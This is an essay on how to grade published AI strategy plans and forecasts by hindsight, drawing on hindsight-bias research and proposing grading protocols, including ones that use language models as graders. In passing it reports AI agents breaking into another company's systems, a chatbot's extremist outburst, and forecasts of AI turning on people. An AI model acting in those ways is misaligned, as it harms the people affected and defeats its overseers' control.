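# Pitfalls in judging AI strategy plans by hindsight

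## What a strategy plan claims and how it can be judged

An AI strategy plan is a published proposal for what some actor should do so that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. The actor can be a government, a company, a set of funders or a loose community of researchers. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine broad approaches in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. The approaches differ over how far governments should get involved, how centralised AI development should be, and how rival powers should deal with one another. Some plans are now old enough that the people who followed them have begun to judge them against what has happened since.

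A plan differs from a forecast, and the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published one of each. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, followed in July 2026 and is a plan. In it, the US and China make a deal to slow AI research, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group describes this as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. If 2030 arrives without a deal, that will hardly count against them as forecasters, because they thought a deal unlikely.

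*AI 2040* contains many forecasts, but most are conditional. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new plan, discusses several in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). One forecast is that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and another is that a covert project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Unless governments make the deal, nobody will learn whether those numbers were right. Plans are hard to grade mainly because much of what a planner asserts concerns a world in which people took the advice.

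### The parts of a plan

A plan is easier to grade in pieces. A good example is the plan that Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, described in a series of posts in April 2026. *Have we already lost?* (Chan, 2026) sketches a three-step route to "victory" as he and others around him understood it in mid-2024.

1. Buy time. The main tool was the responsible scaling policy, a company's voluntary promise to hold back if tests show dangerous capabilities that it cannot yet handle. (The option Chan liked less was to win the AI race by enough to have months of lead to spend.)
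2. Get useful work out of AI systems that are strong enough to double or triple research productivity but not yet too dangerous. This needed techniques for alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, or for control, which means preventing harm even if the aims are wrong. The techniques could be makeshift as long as they held up to that level.
3. Turn the AI systems' work into technical and policy solutions. Chan admits that this step got the least thought, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

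Chan also lists assumptions and the practical approaches that followed from them. The whole thing sorts into five parts:

- The forecast is what the planner expects of the world. Chan's circle expected that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, and that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment unaided.
- The conditions are the things that must be true before the advice applies or can work. There had to be enough political will for conditional commitments, so that a pause was possible once the situation became truly dangerous. Relatively weak AI systems had to yield a lot of useful work. And researchers had to be able to specify the technical problems well enough to hand them over.
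- The actions are what the planner wants people to do. Here they were to invest heavily in the AI company Anthropic, to steer talented people into evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), to develop alignment and control techniques on current models, and to scope out research that was infeasible for now, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a neural network's internal workings. AI labour could be poured into that later.
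- The mechanism is the causal story that leads from the actions to the goal. Evaluations would help gather political will, and they would make conditional commitments possible in the first place, since a company cannot promise to stop at a capability it has no means of detecting. The commitments would buy time, and AI systems would do much of the research in that time.
- The goal was for superintelligence to go well.

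*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, divides plans differently, into an "endgame" and a strategy for reaching it. In an endgame, the risk of existential catastrophe from AI has to become negligible and stay so for a very long time, which is a much stricter standard than Chan's goal. A loose goal like Chan's is easier to agree on but harder to grade, because nobody has said what would count as reaching it.

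When judging a plan by hindsight, the most important distinction is between the forecast behind it and the conditions it needs to succeed. By 2026, for example, Chan thought that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, and he counted this as bad news "insofar as our plans required more time". Someone who expected slower progress made a forecasting error, but the error makes a plan fail only if the plan needed the slower pace. A plan to prepare emergency measures might even benefit from the unexpected speed.

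Planners often leave unstated the conditions their plans depend on. Alexander states one of Plan A's openly: if AI delivers only a few clever gadgets in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and none of it matters. He also says that America acts sensibly in the story "by narrative fiat", while China has to behave believably. America's good sense is therefore an assumption and can't be scored as a prediction. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement identified another political condition, which the text leaves unstated. By 2028, American leaders must have come to see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence bound up with the rivalry with China.

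In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse governance proposals by identifying the assumptions their success depends on. They ask which risks matter and who should oversee frontier AI, who has to act and is able to, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the objectives even if everyone did their part. The last question is about mechanism, and retrospectives that only check whether people carried out a plan miss it.

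A scenario, meaning the course of events that a plan assumes or prepares for, can also combine several conditions, such as when very powerful AI arrives, how fast things change afterwards and how hard it is to make the AI safe. Convergence Analysis wants a plan to hold up across all plausible scenarios, and suggests that such a plan will probably be a set of conditionals, with different strategies for different scenarios. An assessor grading such a plan first has to establish which scenario occurred, and so which strategy applied. Chan's sketch has little branching of this kind and prepares mainly for a world in which conditional commitments are obtainable and have some force.

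People can even disagree about whose plan it was. A commenter on Chan's first post objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after the research centre in Berkeley where many AI safety groups work, and not the plan of the whole field. Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure that other plans could happen too. If the commenter is right, a bad grade for the 2024 plan applies to one cluster of people and is little evidence about those who were pursuing something else at the time.

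Attribution is even harder when critics assemble a plan for someone who never published it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi describes press reports that linked Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the view that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei said it was absurd to think he believes this and pointed to years of essays in favour of democratic control. Zvi found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and the closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide in a 2023 company presentation. An assessor who graded this plan as Amodei's would be grading a view he rejects.

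Chan's text has a different weakness as evidence. Chan was a participant recalling events from nearly two years earlier, so the account is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened.

### Three verdicts on one plan

When people say that a plan worked or failed, they usually mean one of three things, and they often switch between them. They may be judging whether the forecast was accurate, whether the choice was good given what people knew before the events (ex ante), or whether the plan did good, given what people learned afterwards (ex post).

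To judge a choice or a forecast, the assessor needs a baseline, meaning the alternative course of action or the rival forecast to compare it with. Alexander offers Plan A as a baseline, a "floor" for other people's proposals, and asks its opponents to think about what they expect governments to do instead. To judge whether a plan did good, the assessor needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a given actor had done something else. Nobody will ever observe that history, whereas someone could have written down the alternative to a choice at the time.

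Plan A illustrates how much the verdicts on a plan's forecast, the choice to adopt it, and its results can differ. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. The two events are not quite the same, but if we take the figures at face value, we can consider a case where governments adopt the plan and the catastrophe happens anyway. This would not disprove his forecast, since things with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. By his figures, the choice would still have been right, because every alternative was worse. But the plan would have done no good beyond delaying the catastrophe by some years.

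In his retrospective, Chan says he thought on the night of the US election in November 2024 that AI governance was now "on hard mode". He reckons that this assessment has held up, since the new administration opposed or revoked many of the developments he had counted as good signs. The forecast was accurate, but it did not help the plan that he and others had already adopted in mid-2024. He now regards the policy side of that plan as largely a failure and thinks, among other things, that voluntary commitments by single companies are unlikely to hold. He adds that the policy plans failed "in ways that reflect poorly on my naivete in 2024". He can see the failure from 2026, but whether he was naive depends on what he should have known in 2024, which has to be judged on evidence from that time. Inferring naivety from the failure alone would be outcome bias, which means judging the quality of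 a decision by a result that adds no information about the decision.

The ambitious research agendas of 2024 are another case where the quality of a choice has to be judged separately from its results. Chan names mechanistic interpretability and several more theoretical programmes, and finds that none "has really paid off in a massive way". But long shots usually fail. If four agendas each had an independent one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough (an illustrative number), all four would fail about two-thirds of the time. Funding them could still have been the best use of the money if a success would have been valuable enough. Judging that requires knowing the odds and the stakes as they looked in 2024, which a list of disappointing results does not include.

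The three verdicts differ for the bet on Anthropic. In 2024, Chan recalls, the common view was that Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI, and many doubted that it could keep up with rivals that had far more computing power. Plans that needed Anthropic to own some of the world's best models therefore looked suspect. By 2026 Anthropic was competitive, so the sceptics' forecast was wrong and the plans' condition was met. But the evidence available in 2024 favoured the sceptics. Anthropic's best model early that year was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out a year earlier, so someone who declined the bet may have made a good decision even though they missed out. Chan leaves open whether the bet did good. He estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so if the company is wrong about key questions in AI safety, much of the field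 will be wrong too.

Claims of vindication should be sorted in the same way. Gabriel Alfour's group ControlAI campaigns for binding regulation of superintelligence, and some people had advised it to stick to current issues because of "downside risks". In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes, "They were wrong", and reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom have backed the campaign. This is decent evidence against anyone who forecast that politicians would not listen. It is much weaker evidence against the advice he quotes, because a count of supporters does not measure downside risks. It also cannot yet show that the campaign made anyone safer.

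Judgements of a plan's effect also depend on when they are made. In April 2026 Chan was encouraged that makeshift alignment techniques had kept working at higher levels of capability than some had expected, and that models were still "pretty bad" at acting covertly. By the end of July Rodriguez was asking Kokotajlo about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company's systems. Chan had not claimed that nothing would go wrong, so the incident does not refute him, but anyone writing a retrospective in August would have had to address it.

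### What people do with the verdicts

The grades influence later decisions. Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology that Plan A would need, so the plan is already affecting funding even though nobody has adopted it. BlueDot, which trains people for work in AI safety, published notes on how to build a plan for the field. The strengths it suggests building on include more than $100 million a year in philanthropic funding and safety experts' record of predicting AI's course better than others.

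People rely heavily on that record when deciding whose advice to trust. Alexander introduces Plan A by recalling Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" about the years from 2021 to 2025, and *AI 2027* likewise mentions in its author notes that his earlier predictions held up well. Such a record is a reasonable basis for trusting a plan's forecast, but a weaker one for trusting its mechanism. A person can be very good at predicting what AI companies will do without having any special insight into whether a treaty between hostile powers would last ten years, and a record built on things that happened contains few tests of that second skill.

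Verdicts on old plans also shape new ones. Near the start of his third post, Chan promised to outline a new plan the next day. Companies are also publishing proposals that people will judge in a few years. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI makes one of the proposal's conditions explicit by arguing that more cautious developers would fall behind without shared standards.

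The tempting way to answer is to start from how things turned out. But what an outcome shows depends on several other questions, and an assessor does better to settle those first:

1. Reconstruct what people knew when they wrote the plan, from documents of the time where possible.
2. Check whether the plan's conditions came about. Advice for a scenario that never arrived has not had its test.
3. Allow for the plan's own effect on events, because a warning that people heed can end up looking like a false alarm.
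4. Divide the credit and the blame among everyone who had a hand in the result.
5. Compare the plan with the alternatives that were available then, leaving out those that occurred to people only later.
6. Ask how much the good or bad outcome adds to all this.

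## Reconstructing what was known when the plan was written

To judge a choice by what was known when it was made, an assessor has to set aside everything that happened afterwards. Lawrence Chan has to do this when he asks whether he was naive in 2024, and so does anyone else who judges him. Psychologists have been measuring how well people do this for fifty years.

### The experiments on hindsight

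The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about an episode they were unlikely to know, such as Britain's 1814 campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited them, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups each read it with an added sentence that stated a different ending as fact, so three of those groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

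Readers who believed that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, against 34% among readers who knew no ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons, using four episodes and several sets of students. In every one, readers rated an ending as more probable when they thought it had happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The ending they had heard also affected how relevant they found the evidence. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the remark about the officers' caution scored 5.8 among readers who had heard of a British victory and 4.1 among those who had heard of a Gurkha one.

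Fischhoff then told new readers an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of readers who hadn't been told. Another group had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and knowing an ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An assessor faces a similar task when deciding what a planner could have expected.

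FORRT's catalogue of replications lists three attempts to repeat *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12. The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed. It closely resembles the Brazilian study and also added questions about depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be independent.

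Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and got an average of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't in about 61% of random pairings, where 50% would mean no effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, which is about d = 0.35, and called it small. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to grading a plan.

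A small shift in belief can still change many verdicts. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) voted to hire. The rest heard nearly identical testimony as a trial, after the city had hired no one and the river had flooded in the first winter. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided, but 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable.

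So most of the people who knew about the flood condemned a choice that three-quarters of those who didn't had made. They also gave higher estimates of the yearly risk, which suggests hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some students may have picked a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. Many answers were also close to the cut-off (5% and 15% were both popular), so a modest change in belief would move many people across it. A verdict such as "the planners were negligent" depends on the same kind of cut-off.

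### Misremembered, inevitable or foreseeable

Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), come to think the event was bound to happen, or believe they personally could have foreseen it. An assessor should treat these separately, because a document can correct a false memory but can't show whether an event was inevitable.

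Misremembering is the easiest to demonstrate, since there is a record to compare with. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probabilities of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked the same people to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, after three to six months, 84% of them remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. They tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given for events they believed had not happened.

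Many events happened that people had thought extremely unlikely, but they later remembered almost none of these events as having seemed that unlikely. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that seeing the past as free of surprises can lead to many surprises in the future. Someone who remembers expecting everything that happened has no reason to allow for more uncertainty in the next plan.

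An outcome comes to seem inevitable mostly because people have explained it. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when events form a good story, and that even a surprising outcome can produce it once people find a neat explanation for it. Retrospectives on AI strategy consist largely of such explanations. A writer who explains convincingly why voluntary commitments failed makes it harder to imagine that they could have succeeded, even if everything in the explanation is true.

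People's motives also affect how foreseeable they think an outcome was. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. Other studies find less of the bias after bad results. One explanation Roese and Vohs offer is that people who were in charge of a failure tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew all along. If that is right, planners will be too easy on an old plan and outside critics too hard on it. Chan doesn't fit this pattern, since he ran some risk of being too hard on himself.

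### Can hindsight be right?

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that much of this behaviour is rational. He accepts that evidence is sometimes misleading, and that a claim's truth doesn't affect how strongly the old evidence supported it. But an assessor is normally unsure how strong that support was, and the outcome is a clue to its strength.

How things turned out can be a clue to what was known when the plan was written. Assessors rarely have all the evidence that the original decision-makers had. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, an outcome is some reason to think that the decision-makers had better grounds for expecting it than the surviving documents suggest. Anthropic's later success, for instance, is some evidence that people close to the company in 2024 knew things that the doubters did not.

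Hedden's other argument applies even when the assessor has all the evidence. He imagines someone who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but only half remembers the statistical formula for analyzing it. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version was almost certainly correct. Interpreting evidence about AI policy is much less exact than running a regression, so that evidence is even easier to misread.

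How large should the shift be? Hedden gives no figure, but his argument implies one. Let S be the probability that the old evidence really supported for some claim. Suppose the assessor is unsure about S and has no other information about the claim. Once the claim turns out to be true, the assessor's best estimate of S should rise by the variance of S divided by its average:

E[S | true] − E[S] = Var(S) / E[S]

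Suppose an assessor thinks the evidence available in 2024 supported either a 30% or a 50% chance of some event, and finds both readings equally plausible, so their best estimate is 40%. If the event happens, the odds become five to three in favor of the 50% reading, and the best estimate rises to 42.5%. The assessor would need to be far more uncertain about the evidence to justify moving from 40% to 60%.

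With four possible endings, the average starting probability in Fischhoff's study was 25%. The same formula would justify the 10.8-point rise he found if readers' uncertainty about the right probability had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much doubt is believable for a short passage about an unfamiliar war. Fischhoff allowed that readers might be learning something from the ending, although he doubted that this was the main reason for the rise. The formula can also account for some of the flood verdicts, since a small rational shift would have moved students near the 10% line across it.

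Someone who has forgotten a number can sensibly use the outcome to help guess it, but a person who did this well would guess too high about as often as too low. That does not explain how Fischhoff and Beyth's subjects misremembered their Nixon forecasts. Most erred in the direction of what had happened, crediting themselves with more foresight than they'd had.

Hedden says his defence is partial, since people can shift their judgements too far, or do so because it flatters them. He also suspects that trying to remove the bias may make judgements worse. That concern has some merit when assessors are judging what the old evidence supported, but not when they are checking what someone wrote or believed at the time, because they can look that up.

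### A procedure, and the evidence for its remedies

Most of the obvious remedies for hindsight bias fail. In their survey of earlier research, Kamin and Rachlinski report that urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and warning them about the bias made no difference. Expertise does not reliably protect against it either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task reduced the bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias. An assessor therefore needs a procedure that relies less on willpower.

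Reconstruction starts with the dated first version of the plan, because authors correct web pages and reissue policies, and a later version may include what they learned from events. Each version should be assessed against what people knew on its date. For the plan that Chan describes, his posts of April 2026 can only be a guide to what to look for. The evidence would be grant applications, talks and company policies from 2024, which should be trusted over his memory if they contradict it.

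Next, the assessor lists the plan's claims before looking up any results. Fischhoff's readers changed their minds about which facts mattered once they knew the ending, and an assessor who searches an old plan for hits and misses will do the same. Most assessors of AI plans already know the main events, so they should have little choice about what to list. They can list every claim about the future in order, including the dull ones, and write beside each what would count as its coming true. A second person can then look up the results.

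The next source is forecasts that other people made at the time. With these, a reviewer can rely on data instead of guessing what was foreseeable, which Fischhoff's third group of readers got wrong. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus keep dated histories of their estimates, and surveys, essays and minutes of hearings can fill some of the gaps. The sample should include forgotten people whose forecasts were wrong. Someone who searches only for a person who predicted the event will usually find one, even if nobody had good reason to expect it.

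Last, the assessor writes out how people would have explained the opposite outcome. This is easy for Anthropic, because if the company had fallen behind, retrospectives would have repeated the sceptics' case from 2024. Readers would have found that explanation convincing, and some would have added that the backers ignored plain facts. Since the evidence from 2024 could have supported that explanation so well, Anthropic's success was hardly obvious in advance.

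This last step has the best experimental support. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then estimated how likely it had looked beforehand. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Writing the reasons down seems to matter. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge reminded 25 of the students in the trial that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who got no such advice. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the studies that succeeded in reducing the bias had made people state their reasons, whereas their own only invited people to imagine alternatives.

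The exercise can also backfire. In several experiments, people asked for ten explanations of an outcome that never happened found the task difficult, took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was far-fetched, and showed more hindsight bias than people asked for two. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. They also distinguish imagining another outcome from picking out one cause that would have changed the outcome, such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won". The second gives a tidy explanation of the defeat and can strengthen the bias. So the assessor should keep the facts of 2024 as they were and explain how they could have led to a different outcome, without starting from the one thing the planners should have done.

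Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective, but in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies designed to reduce hindsight bias did not show a smaller bias than other studies. This doesn't refute the physicians' result, because the meta-analysis pools many remedies, including weak ones, and the studies it compares also differ in other ways. But it is a reason to expect only a modest improvement.

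Keeping the judge ignorant of the outcome would work better. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn about the damage, and Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely. They add that it is hardly practical, since jurors can infer from the trial itself that something went wrong. Finding a reader who knows enough about AI to judge a 2024 plan but hasn't heard what happened next would be even harder.

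### AI systems as graders

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who once directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, published assessments of old AI safety documents that Anthropic's Claude models had written. The break-in at Hugging Face had prompted him to ask how prescient the early AI safety community had been. He gave Claude four texts from before 2015:

- an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, drafted in 2006 on AI and global risk;
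- Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have;
- the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*;
- a 2013 conversation in which Muehlhauser himself took part, along with Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and two others.

For each text, he asked Claude roughly how accurate or prescient it seemed and which of its claims were most clearly wrong, then had Claude look for problems in its own findings and correct them. In his summary, Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. Some of the drives Omohundro described had appeared, though in systems unlike those he had in mind. Yudkowsky came out as both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

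Muehlhauser published the gist of his prompts, asked for misses as well as hits, and said he had not vetted the results, which are a useful first draft. But to call a claim "prescient" is to judge both that it came true and that it was hard to foresee at the time. A grader has to know the outcome to make the first judgement, but knowing it makes the second harder.

Claude learned about the outcomes in training, along with a great deal of later writing about them and about these documents. Hindsight bias also occurs in written accounts, including Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on such text can pick up a slanted version of the past even if it never made a forecast that it could misremember. Telling the model to ignore what it knows resembles Fischhoff's instruction to answer as if one did not know the ending, and the model can't turn off everything it learned from text written after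 2014. We can't tell from the experiments on people how large the effect is in a language model.

Researchers who test language models as forecasters face the same problem, which they call leakage. A model seems to predict an event that its training text already described. Search tools can also let in later knowledge, because a page with an old date may contain recent edits. In a forecasting test, leakage shows up as a suspiciously good score. It can be harder to spot in an assessment of an old plan, where it may only affect which passages the model quotes and which it treats as asides.

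Claude's check of its own work would not have caught this, because the checker had the same information about outcomes as the writer. Hindsight also shaped the choice of documents, since Muehlhauser looked at the early safety writers after an incident that resembled their warnings. He did not have Claude grade sceptics from the same years, so the results can't show whether the safety writers foresaw more than other people did. For the 2013 conversation, the grader came from a company whose chief executive was one of the speakers. That isn't evidence of favouritism, but using a model from another developer would have been an easy precaution.

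A better protocol would divide the work. One model, or a person, extracts the claims from the dated text and finalizes the list before anyone grades it. A model whose training ended before the plan came out then estimates how probable each claim looked at the time. Some older models would do for a plan from mid-2024, though they are weaker than current ones. The assessor should check their stated cut-off by quizzing them about later events. After the estimates are made, a current model with access to sources determines what happened, and a person checks a random sample of its findings against the original documents.

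The assessor can also measure the grader's hindsight bias directly, using Fischhoff's design. The test needs claims that were settled after the grader's training ended, so that it can't know their outcomes. The assessor tells the grader that a claim came true in a random half of the runs and that it failed in the other half, and each time asks what probability a well-informed reader would have given the claim beforehand. Because the stated outcomes are random, they carry no information about what readers thought, and any difference between the two halves is error. If the difference is ten percentage points, the grader's estimates of what was foreseeable are accurate to within ten points at best. Testing people this way requires new subjects for each outcome, but a model can start each run with no memory of the previous one.

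Using an older model mostly fails for texts as old as Muehlhauser's, because the language models in ordinary use all have training data that includes material written long afterwards. The remaining source is the human record from those years, including what reviewers and sceptics wrote about these documents when they were new.

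## Checking whether the plan's conditions came about

Once an assessor has worked out what the planners knew, the next step is to check whether the conditions they planned for came about. Usually some appear on schedule and others appear late or not at all, so the assessor has to work out which ones the plan needed.

### Scenarios that came true in part

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is an unusually thorough check of a scenario against events. The group used the quantitative predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 to calculate a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

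In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and become superintelligent during 2027. The group published it in April 2025, about 21 months before the start of that year and 33 months before its end. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those intervals stretch to roughly 32 and 50 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. With that correction, its model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

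The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Of the 15 predictions, 7 were about compute, the computing power used for AI, which grew mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to combine the results for each category, which gave 58% to 66%, because most of its uncertainty was about what AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. That reason is sensible, and the choice makes the scenario look less accurate, which is some reassurance that the group wasn't flattering itself. But the gap between 58% and 84% comes entirely from the choice of average, so an assessor should choose an averaging method before looking up any results.

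The 80% time horizon for coding advanced at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this measure to track progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The higher figure compares actual progress with a typical run of the forecasting group's April 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. The lower figure compares it with the curve on a graph that the group shared at the time, which contained an error.

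Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different purposes. Anyone grading what the group told the public should use 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the graph, while anyone judging whether the group's reasoning about time horizons was sound should use 1.04. The same choice will arise at the end of 2026. If the world is moving at the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon by then would be about three working weeks under the original model and about a year under the group's newer one.

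Results varied a lot around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, compared with June in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, while in the scenario it rose from 72% to 85%. AI was also speeding up AI research by less than the scenario projected, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

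The group found most of its qualitative predictions on pace, but these are harder to use. The group admits that its prediction about the written specification that tells a model how to behave was "an easy one" and was already accurate when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as some chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024, but xAI's chatbot Grok then began calling itself MechaHitler. A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not encourage. Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and partly its own, so the group left open whether it counted against the prediction.

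For judging a plan, the scenario's most important miss may be the size of the leading company's lead, not the pace of progress. The scenario gave that company a lead of 3 to 9 months over its rivals, but in February the group put the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. Chan's 2024 plan included the option of winning the race and using the lead to work on safety, which depended far more on having that lead than on any particular date. If AI had progressed at exactly the predicted speed but the lead had still been missing, the option would have been unavailable even though the forecast would have scored close to 100%.

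An overall grade for a scenario is weak evidence of whether a plan's conditions came about. The assessor should check each condition separately and give no weight to predictions that the plan did not rely on. For example, an assessor judging a plan about inspections can ignore revenue forecasts, however accurate they were.

People often assume that a scenario's date is the authors' median, the year by which the authors thought the event as likely as not to have happened. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, and for an event that might come soon or might take decades, the median is normally later than the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total only passes 50% in 2029. An arrival in 2029 would match this forecaster's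 median, although a reader who took 2027 for the median could call it two years late.

Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out. In February 2026 he gave 2029 for the full automation of coding, with superintelligence about a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland gave the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Someone who compares these figures with the year in the title will overestimate how much the authors changed their minds.

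The grades go out of date. The *AI 2027* team's timelines grew longer during 2025, but by July 2026 Astral Codex Ten was crediting *AI 2027* with having predicted the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". That month one member of the team gave a median of 2028 or 2029 and said that a proper reassessment was due. In the *AI 2040* story, published at the same time, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing, which fits Kokotajlo's February figures. Lifland and his colleagues had warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. A plan that needed a fast takeoff should therefore get a provisional grade.

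### Conditions that never arose

Many plans need several conditions to hold at once, which happens less often than one might expect. If a plan has four independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Even if the author is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, at least one condition will fail about three times out of four. Such a failure is expected and doesn't indicate bad judgement.

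The most likely outcome, with a 41% chance, is that exactly three of the four conditions hold, so plans of this kind will often fall just one condition short. It would count more against the author if at most one condition held. That has only about an 8% chance if the author's figures are right, so the assessor would have some reason to think the author overconfident.

Real conditions are seldom independent. If one political mood produces all four, they will tend to hold or fail together, and the chance that all four hold can be as high as 70%. If some conditions make others less likely, that chance can fall to zero. For example, a frightening accident might create the political will for a pause but also show that it is too late for a pause to help. Authors who give a separate probability for each condition should also say how the conditions are connected, so that readers can tell how likely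 they thought the full set was.

An author can also forecast what will happen if the conditions hold. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. If the conditions don't hold, forecasting sites usually void the question, so bettors get their stakes back and nobody receives a score.

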